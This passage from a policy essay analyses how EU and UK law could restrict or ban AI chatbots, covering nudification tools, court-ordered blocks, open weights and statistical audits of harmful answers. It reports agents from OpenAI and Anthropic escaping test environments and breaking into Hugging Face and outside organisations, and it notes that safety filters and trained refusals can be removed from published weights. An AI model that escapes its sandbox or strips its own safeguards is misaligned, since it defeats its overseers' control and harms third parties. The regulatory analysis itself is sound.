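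The AI Office may also lack the staff for this work. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the office cannot run its own evaluations, it will have to rely on what developers tell it.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first formal cases may concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December 2026 the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could open the investigations that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information.

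The requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

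It is doubtful whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service.

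A Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official accepted that the Commission will not police testing itself, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

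The Commission's position makes sense as policy, since a safety test that goes wrong should not free a company from its safety duties. The Act's wording supports this position less well, because most of the Act applies when a developer places a system on the market. An agent that breaks into a company's servers affects the market, but its developer has not placed it there.

The Commission may have a stronger argument based on how companies use their models internally. According to OpenAI's own report, an internal-only research model played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses in-house but never releases. If so, a company that uses an unreleased model for its ordinary business could not claim that the model was only for research.

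The duty to report incidents also raises the question of whether the Act covers testing. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems. The Act could only have required that report if it covers at least some testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable too, but that future incidents may not be.

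Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal would be a poor remedy. An internal research model was never on the market, so it can't be withdrawn from it, and withdrawing ChatGPT would take a product away from its users because of a fault in OpenAI's laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can simply say it has shut down one model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the safety problems are solved. That would address the cause of the incidents without taking anything away from the public.

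### The ban on nudification tools

The June amendments also added non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material to the practices the AI Act prohibits. This ban began to apply in early December 2026. It covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It treats three situations differently:

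- A tool built for the purpose. Nobody may put it on the EU market, whatever filters it has.
- A general system without adequate safeguards. Its provider breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if users can get them without significant technical changes, and if the safeguards do not reliably prevent them or correct reported misuse.
- The use of any system. A company or other organisation that uses a system to make such images breaks the law even if the system itself is lawful.

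An authority does not have to show that a tool built for a prohibited purpose has harmed anyone. This is easy to defend for an app designed to make nude images of people without their consent, because it has almost no lawful use. Legislators banned the whole category, so regulators don't have to collect complaints about each new app.

Whether a general system such as Grok is legal depends on the quality of its safeguards, which can include filters, refusal training, limits on use or other measures. The ban therefore works as an order to filter properly. A provider that fails to do so faces removal from the market, though it can return once it fixes the safeguards. It also risks a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

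The word "reproducible" in the new rule would have mattered in the Dutch case against Grok, because xAI's side said that Offlimits' prompts failed when xAI's side repeated them. Under the rule, an authority would want to know how often the prompts worked and in which version of Grok.

The rule might also make it easier to test filters for child abuse images, which the law hindered in the Dutch case. The amendments allow such tests only where national law recognises a defence for them, so providers in other countries still cannot test their filters properly.

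A provider could object that "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is too vague a standard when the penalty is so large. The preamble clarifies the standard a little by specifying measures that match the state of the art and that demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Unlike the Dutch order, this allows some residual harm, but it gives no figure, so a provider whose filter stops 99% of attempts cannot be sure it is within the law.

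The ban also restricts expression. The legislators replied that it is closely tailored, since it leaves out consensual images, cartoons and art that does not realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts. That seems a good answer for sexual images of real people. General systems may still refuse to make some lawful nude pictures as a precaution, but that loss is small compared with the harm to people shown in sexual images without their consent.

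A more serious objection is that the ban is too narrow. It does not cover realistic pictures that keep the intimate parts hidden, so a tool that puts a classmate in a bikini falls outside it. Many of the images that caused the outcry over Grok were of this kind. The AI Act's rules on use also leave out people acting privately, so a teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo comes under national criminal law instead. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than enforcing the old ones. That doubt has some force here, because data protection law let the Dutch judge act without waiting for the ban.

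### Article 51(3) of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, search engines and other services that carry or find people's content. Article 51(3) allows a temporary block on a whole service, but only as a last resort. The national regulator must have used up its other powers, the breach must be continuing and causing serious harm, and no other European or national law may offer a way to prevent that harm. Two further steps follow:

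1. The regulator requires the company's management to draw up a plan to end the breach and carry it out.
2. If the plan fails, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access. It may do so only if the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

The regulator normally has to give interested parties at least two weeks to comment before it goes to court. The company and others who show a legitimate interest, which could include users, may take part in the proceedings. The block lasts four weeks. The court can allow the regulator to renew it for further four-week periods, up to a number the court sets. Before each renewal, the regulator must check that the company has still not fixed the problem and that the block does not unduly restrict lawful information. It has to consider how many people the block affects and whether they have good alternatives.

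This is the most careful procedure here, and it would have prevented most of the mistakes in the Turkish and Russian blocking cases. Its weakness is that it requires a crime that threatens life or safety. Fake nude pictures of adults are often criminal and do great harm, but a court might not accept that they threaten the victims' safety. The regulator could then only keep issuing fines and orders.

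In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act as a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months, until December, to start meeting the extra duties this brings. It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates, including risks to minors and to fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit each year. X had left Grok out of its risk reports, but OpenAI's reports will have to cover ChatGPT because it is itself the designated service.

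Designation also makes the Commission the main enforcer, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. The Commission cannot block ChatGPT itself, but once it has used up its own powers, it can ask the regulator in the company's home country to use Article 51(3). OpenAI's home country for this purpose is Ireland, so an Irish court would have to decide whether to block it.

Courts will probably have to settle how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Legislators wrote the Act for services that pass on or find other people's material. An answer that a chatbot composes for one user fits that description badly, though a web search fits it much better.

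Under the June amendments, when an AI system is a very large platform or search engine, or part of one, the AI Office also supervises it under the AI Act. According to the preamble, the assessment should start with the risk reports and audits required by the Digital Services Act, but the AI Office can still use its own powers to investigate breaches afterwards. If the Commission found that ChatGPT breached the AI Act, it could therefore have it withdrawn under that Act without first going to court.

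### British restriction orders

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a court can make two kinds of order at Ofcom's request. A service restriction order applies to businesses that support the offending service. It can require a payment company to stop handling the service's payments, advertisers to withdraw from it, or a search engine to stop listing it. An access restriction order requires internet providers and app stores to make the service hard to reach.

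Ofcom has to show that the company broke a duty under the Act and that the breach continues. Normally it must also show that the company has ignored Ofcom's formal decision or would be likely to, but it can go to court without showing this if the risk of harm is serious enough. The judges then decide whether the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk, and they must consider users' rights.

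To get an access restriction order, Ofcom also needs to show that cutting off money and advertising would not be enough to prevent significant harm. Considering those measures first is sensible, because a service that loses its income may comply while its users still have access. The Act also allows interim orders when a breach is only likely but the possible harm is too severe to wait for proof.

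By the end of 2025 Ofcom had not asked for any of these orders. It had fined several companies, including the American message board 4chan, which owed £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in the United States. An order against internet providers would suit such a case better than the dispute with X, which has answered Ofcom's questions and faces no provisional finding. The orders are of little use against a standalone chatbot, because most of its answers fall outside the Act.

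### How the thresholds compare

| Law | Who decides | What the authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A risk and a breach that the company did not correct in time |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate |
| AI Act, nudification ban | National authority or AI Office | A forbidden purpose, or a reproducible fault and inadequate safeguards |
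| Digital Services Act, Article 51(3) | Court | A continuing breach, serious harm, a crime that threatens life or safety, and the failure of every other power |
| Online Safety Act | Court | A continuing breach, and that the order is proportionate to the harm |

The laws on online content require a judge to approve a block in advance. Under the AI Act, an authority can act alone, and the company can challenge the decision afterwards. Acting without a judge made sense when product safety law dealt with heaters and toys, because taking a heater off sale doesn't restrict anyone's speech. But a chatbot is also a source of information, and its users lose access to it whichever law the authority uses. A regulator that expects to lose before a judge under the Digital Services Act may be tempted to treat the same problem as a product fault.

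An authority acting under the AI Act is still bound by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and judges can overturn its decision. But the Conseil d'État took almost a year to annul the TikTok block in New Caledonia, so a ruling made after a ban takes effect may come too late for users. Unless the danger is urgent, the authority should ask for a court's approval before it withdraws a chatbot with millions of users.

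### Models with published weights

All of these measures work only if someone can still withdraw the system. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that result from training. Anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can then run the model without the developer's help. Ordering a recall achieves very little, because the developer cannot disable the copies and usually does not know who has them.

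DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. When the Garante ordered DeepSeek at the end of that month to stop processing Italians' data, other companies were already offering R1 on their own servers. The order did not apply to them and hardly needed to, because they could run the model without sending conversations to DeepSeek. But if the Garante had been worried about something the model could do, such as helping to make a weapon, those companies' copies would have posed the same danger.

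It has already proved hard to withdraw an image generator after its release. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied training images for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on that version unless the models had safeguards. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason, but other people had kept copies and put them back online.

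A ban can still apply to the websites that host a model, the app stores that carry apps built on it, and the companies that sell access to it. This is worth doing when the harm comes mostly from casual users. A schoolboy who can't find a nudification app in the app store may not know how to install an image model on his own computer. A ban gives much less protection against a criminal group or a hostile state, which needs only one copy of the model.

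Filters have the same problem because a separate filter runs on the operator's servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. They can often remove the model's trained refusals too, with a little more training. The nudification ban partly allows for this, because only what users can do without significant technical changes counts. Its preamble also says that there may be limits to what a provider can reasonably correct after an open-source release.

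An authority worried about a dangerous ability therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights. It may have test results by then, but it will have no record of harm from the public version. The research exemption matters most at this stage, because the Commission's powers may not cover a model that has not yet reached the market, and recalling a model after its weights are published achieves very little.

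## A threshold worked out with numbers

None of these statutes contains a figure for how much residual harm is too much, so judges and regulators have to decide what is "necessary" or "proportionate" without one. They can use arithmetic to see which facts would change their decision and to help tell a lasting fault from a few unlucky answers, though it cannot settle the legal question. The values below are illustrative unless a source is named.

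### When a ban does better than a filter

Suppose an authority can either leave a chatbot running behind a filter or ban it. The comparison depends on seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of requests that are harmful | 0.0001 |
| r | Share of the harm that the filter catches | 0.99 |
| f | Share of lawful requests that the filter blocks | 0.02 |
| d | Share of harmful use that moves elsewhere after a ban | 0.5 |
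| s | Share of lawful use that moves elsewhere after a ban | 0.5 |
| h | Harm of one harmful output | Unknown |
| b | Benefit of one lawful output | Unknown |

Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter lets one of them through. Half of harmful use moves to another service after a ban, so the ban prevents half a harmful output on average. The filter also passes 979,902 of the 999,900 lawful requests. After a ban, users get half of those answers elsewhere and lose the other 489,951. The ban does better only if one harmful output does more than about 980,000 times as much harm as one lawful output does good.

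In general, a ban does better when

p(1 − r)(1 − d)h > (1 − p)(1 − f)(1 − s)b

The left side is the harm a ban prevents per request, and the right side is the benefit it eliminates. Requests that the filter already blocks appear on neither side, because those users have to look elsewhere with or without a ban.

If the filter catches only half the harm (r = 0.5), 50 harmful outputs get through and a ban prevents 25 of them. The threshold falls to about 19,600.

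These multiples are easier to judge in money. Suppose an average lawful answer saves its user a minute, worth 20 cents. With the strong filter, a ban would be worthwhile only if the average harmful answer did about €196,000 of harm. With the weak one, €3,900 would be enough. If one harmful answer in a thousand led to a death, and the government would pay €5 million to prevent a death, the average harm would be €5,000. That would justify banning the chatbot with the weak filter but not with the strong one. A ban imposed while the filter was weak should therefore end once the company has improved it.

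The number of requests does not appear in the inequality because it multiplies both sides equally, so only the rates matter. Four hundred harmful answers a week are a much stronger argument for banning a service that gives 10,000 answers a week than one that gives ten million. The count is still useful for deciding how urgently to act and which service to inspect first.

### Which quantities matter most

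The harm a filter misses affects the threshold far more than the lawful requests it blocks do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the version of its filter built for everyday use refused 0.05% of real traffic. Using that figure for f instead of 2% raises the threshold only from 980,000 to about 999,000. Even a filter that blocked half of all lawful requests would only halve the threshold.

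False positives matter much more in deciding whether to have a filter at all. In the first example, filtering is better than doing nothing once a harmful output does about 200 times as much harm as a lawful one does good, and it remains better than a ban until that ratio reaches 980,000. An average f can also hide a heavy burden on some users. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* paper found that its filters blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would notice them much more than most people.

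Authorities can overestimate r if they test a filter separately from the model. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests by itself, and a filter catches 78 of the same 100. If the filter worked equally well on refused and answered requests, about nine would get past both. But if it catches 54 of the 60 that the model refuses and only 24 of the 40 that it answers, 16 get past both. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found this pattern in every category of harm it examined. Taken together, the four filters it tested caught refused requests between 1.13 and 1.88 times as often as answered ones. An authority should therefore measure r on the whole system, counting only what reaches the user.

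The result also depends on which requests count as harmful. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a model with published weights, refused or deflected 94.7% of clearly harmful test requests and answered 87.7% of clearly harmless ones. When the testers included ambiguous requests, those figures fell to 88.9% and 81.5%. With p, d and s as in the example, the threshold is about 165,000 for the clear cases and 73,000 for the full set. About half the test conversations were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, so its error rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

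The evidence on s is poor. Two studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT suggest different answers, and neither measured s directly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* found that programmers' output recovered within days, which suggests that most of them soon found a way back or a substitute. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. They also argued that rival chatbots and tools for getting round the block made little difference to their results. If they are right, many users did not find a good replacement.

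If 90% of lawful users can switch but only half of harmful ones can, the threshold in the first example drops from 980,000 to 196,000. If those percentages are reversed, it rises to 4.9 million. Determined criminals will probably look harder for a substitute than someone who wants help with a letter, but a teenager acting on impulse may give up. If d is exactly 1, a ban prevents no harm, however serious. Anthropic's tests of other models suggest that d was close to 1 for the Fable 5 bypass.

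### Removing one feature

The calculation can give the wrong answer if it treats a chatbot as a single unit. Extra recipe requests lower p and make a ban harder to justify, which is reasonable because the ban would end the recipes too. But those requests are irrelevant if the company can switch off the harmful part and keep the recipes.

The Decoder reported that about 65% of the images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's (CCDH) sample from Grok's image tool were sexualised. Assuming that every sexualised image counts as harmful, that there is no filter and that d equals s, removing the tool is worthwhile once one such image does 0.54 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. "Sexualised" is a broad label, and if only one in ten of those images did harm, the threshold would be about 14. Counting only the images of children, about 0.5% of the sample, raises it to about 197. Most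 people would consider a sexual image of a child far more than 197 times as bad as an ordinary picture is good, so the case for removing the tool doesn't depend on the broad label.

Other ways of measuring the images give different shares. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Using that share instead of 65% raises the first threshold from 0.54 to 0.89, which would hardly affect the decision.

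To compare all three options, suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 20,000 of them for images. At CCDH's share, 13,000 of those images are harmful and 7,000 are not. Assume that all the text answers are harmless and that the company's filter blocks half the harmful images and a tenth of the others. Assume also that when a ban or removal ends some use, half of that use moves elsewhere, and that one harmful image does ten times as much harm as a lawful output does good.

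| Option | Harmful images | Lawful outputs | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 6,500 | 986,300 | 921,300 |
| Remove the image tool | 3,250 | 983,150 | 950,650 |
| Ban the chatbot | 3,250 | 493,150 | 460,650 |

The last two rows include what users obtain from other services. Removing the tool prevents as much harm as the ban and keeps 490,000 more lawful answers, so it beats the ban whatever the value of h. It also beats the filter once the harm from a harmful image exceeds 0.97 times the good from a lawful output. The ban beats the filter only when that ratio reaches about 152. At a ratio of ten, removing the tool is the best option, but anyone comparing only a filter and a ban would keep the filter.

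These totals cover only new images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

### Where the formula fails

Averages are a poor guide to catastrophic or irreversible harm. If one answer in a billion gave a terrorist the missing step for a weapon, the product of p and h could be enormous, but nobody could estimate p from past answers. Even if a regulator checked a million random answers and found no such answer, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million at the usual 95% confidence limit, which is 3,000 times one in a billion. A regulator worried about such an event has to rely on tests of the model's capabilities and has to act before any harm is on record.

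Those tests do not give a stable value for h either. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls thresholds for extreme cybersecurity risk inherently difficult to set. An ability that counts as advanced today may become routine for defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale ranks the harm of jailbreaks but does not measure any offsetting benefit.

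Some wrongs should not be traded against convenience at all. No number of holiday pictures makes up for a sexual image of a real child, and a court will not weigh the system's useful outputs against it. A company can also break data protection law even if p is zero. Free expression limits when the calculation can justify a ban. A government may not close a service for its political views just because it has put a high value on h.

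In ordinary cases, the main problem is that nobody knows p. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts. These messages need a careful answer, so the share that receives a harmful one should be lower still. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such estimates considerably.

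Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time for both harmful and harmless messages. In a million messages with 100 harmful ones, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999, so counting the flags would overestimate p about a hundredfold. Detection methods give different results even for more common problems. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, between 3.0% and 5.8% contained a toxic answer, depending on the method. Toxic answers include rude ones, but an error of that size in p would still nearly double or halve the threshold.

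### Telling a pattern from bad luck

People can measure p more reliably by reading a random sample of answers. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar method for YouTube, in which reviewers check the videos from a sample of views to estimate the share of views that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules. YouTube (2021) put that share at 0.16% to 0.18%.

Suppose a health regulator does this with answers about medicine doses from Fennel, the hypothetical chatbot. The regulator will tolerate one dangerous answer in a thousand (0.1%) and wants an alarm if the rate is five in a thousand (0.5%). Three of the first 80 answers sampled are dangerous. That is nearly 4%, but the sample is small, so the high rate might be due to chance.

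*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) provides a way to decide. The regulator first chooses the error rates it will accept, here a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a bad system. It then keeps a running score and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, rather than fixing the sample size in advance.

1. The score starts at zero, and reviewers judge one randomly chosen answer at a time.
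2. A dangerous answer adds 1.609 to the score. Such an answer is five times as likely at the alarm rate as at the tolerated rate, and 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5.
3. A harmless answer subtracts about 0.004, the effect of being slightly less likely at the alarm rate (0.995 against 0.999).
4. If the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.50, the regulator raises an alarm. If it falls to ln(0.10/0.99), or −2.29, the regulator accepts that the system is within the tolerated rate. Between the two limits it keeps sampling.

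Fennel's three dangerous answers add 4.83 and the 77 harmless ones subtract 0.31, so the score is 4.52 and the alarm goes off. A chatbot at the tolerated rate would give at least three dangerous answers in about one of every 13,000 samples of 80 answers. A chatbot at the alarm rate would do so in about one of every 130, which is a hundred times as often. Two dangerous answers alone can never set off the alarm, however early they come. If Fennel gave no dangerous answers, it would pass after 572 answers.

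The test needs roughly a thousand answers on average if Fennel's true rate is either 0.1% or 0.5%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 2,100. If the regulator wanted to distinguish much lower rates, such as one in a million from five in a million, even a system that never gave a bad answer would need a sample of about 573,000 to pass. Sampling from the topic that causes concern is therefore better than sampling from everything Fennel writes.

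If reviewers wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless answers as dangerous, a perfect chatbot would fail the test about nine times in ten. Such mistakes are a real risk with difficult material, since the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. At least two people should check every answer that counts against the company.

The regulator should also restart the score for each new version of the model. After 500 harmless answers from the old version, the score is about −2.0, and the new version would have to give five dangerous answers instead of three to set off the alarm. A new fault could therefore go unnoticed for longer. Restarting the score does not erase the company's record of earlier faults.

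### Vaccine monitoring

Health authorities already use a version of Wald's test to monitor vaccines. The CDC and several American healthcare organisations run the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which compares the number of illnesses after vaccination with the number normally expected. Wald's original test was awkward for this because it requires an exact alternative in advance, such as a doubling of the risk. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the vaccine maker Pfizer, reports that a badly chosen alternative can delay a warning or miss the danger.

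The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) to solve this problem. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how it works. Each time new data arrive, analysts find the level of risk that best fits all the data so far. If that level is higher than normal, they calculate how much better it fits the data than the normal level. They issue a signal when the result passes a limit they set before monitoring began, which accounts for how often they will look.

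In 2005 the Datalink's monitoring programme found more seizures among young children who had received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Doctors then switched to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. The same year, reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, increased after a new meningitis vaccine, but the programme found no link and vaccination continued. Random audits could likewise help a chatbot regulator expose a real fault or clear a company after a wave of alarming stories.

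Some signals turn out to be wrong. Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, but Gandhi and colleagues report that the increase did not last. Changes in data collection can also mislead. When the Datalink's team first tried Wald's test on vaccines with known risks, an older whooping cough vaccine wrongly appeared safer than its replacement. The team explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that recorded seizure rates had been changing, most likely because hospitals and clinics were collecting more data. An AI company could likewise seem to get worse after introducing a better detector for harmful answers.

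*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also used sequential tests, to detect whether an AI provider had secretly replaced some of a model's answers with another model's. In simulations, Wald's test wrongly accused 2.35% of honest providers, below the allowed 5%. Detecting replacements was easier than judging harm because nobody had to decide whether an answer was dangerous.

### What an alarm should lead to

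Crossing the upper limit should open a review, not trigger a ban. Wald's test shows that the rate is probably too high, but not why, how much harm followed or whether a milder measure would work. A regulator that tests 50 good chatbots at a 1% error rate also has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The more careful vaccine studies follow up their signals too. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used further analyses whenever a signal crossed the limit. Only six of the 18 studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed reported such a follow-up with a more robust method.

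For Fennel, the review should begin with the three dangerous answers. If one fault produced all three and the company can reproduce it, the regulator can order a repair. The regulator would consider a ban only if the repair failed and the fault could not be separated from the rest of the chatbot.

The review also has to consider who was asking. Wald's test assumes that each answer is an independent draw from a stable rate, and users who seek out harmful answers break that assumption. If somebody posts a working jailbreak on a forum and thousands of people try it that night, the share of harmful answers jumps although the chatbot has not changed. To check whether the chatbot itself has changed, the regulator can give it the same prompts every month and see whether it complies more often. Three harmful answers may also come from one persistent user, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence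 than three. The regulator can reduce this problem by sampling no more than one answer per user.

Complaints and deliberate attacks cannot replace the random sample. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that testers who look for difficult cases cannot draw conclusions about average performance. Their test instead checks whether a system fails too often on any sizeable group of requests. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake and bets that the system fails too often on the groups they suspect. If the system meets the standard for every group, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. An auditor who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when the stake has grown a hundredfold. The test works even if the auditor chooses each case after seeing the last result, and sometimes needs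 as few as 20 answers.

A weak auditor may miss a fault, so passing the test does not prove that a system is safe. If the auditor finds one, such as Fennel often giving wrong doses for premature babies, the company can start repairing it at once. The regulator would still need the random sample to find out how often parents receive such a wrong answer.
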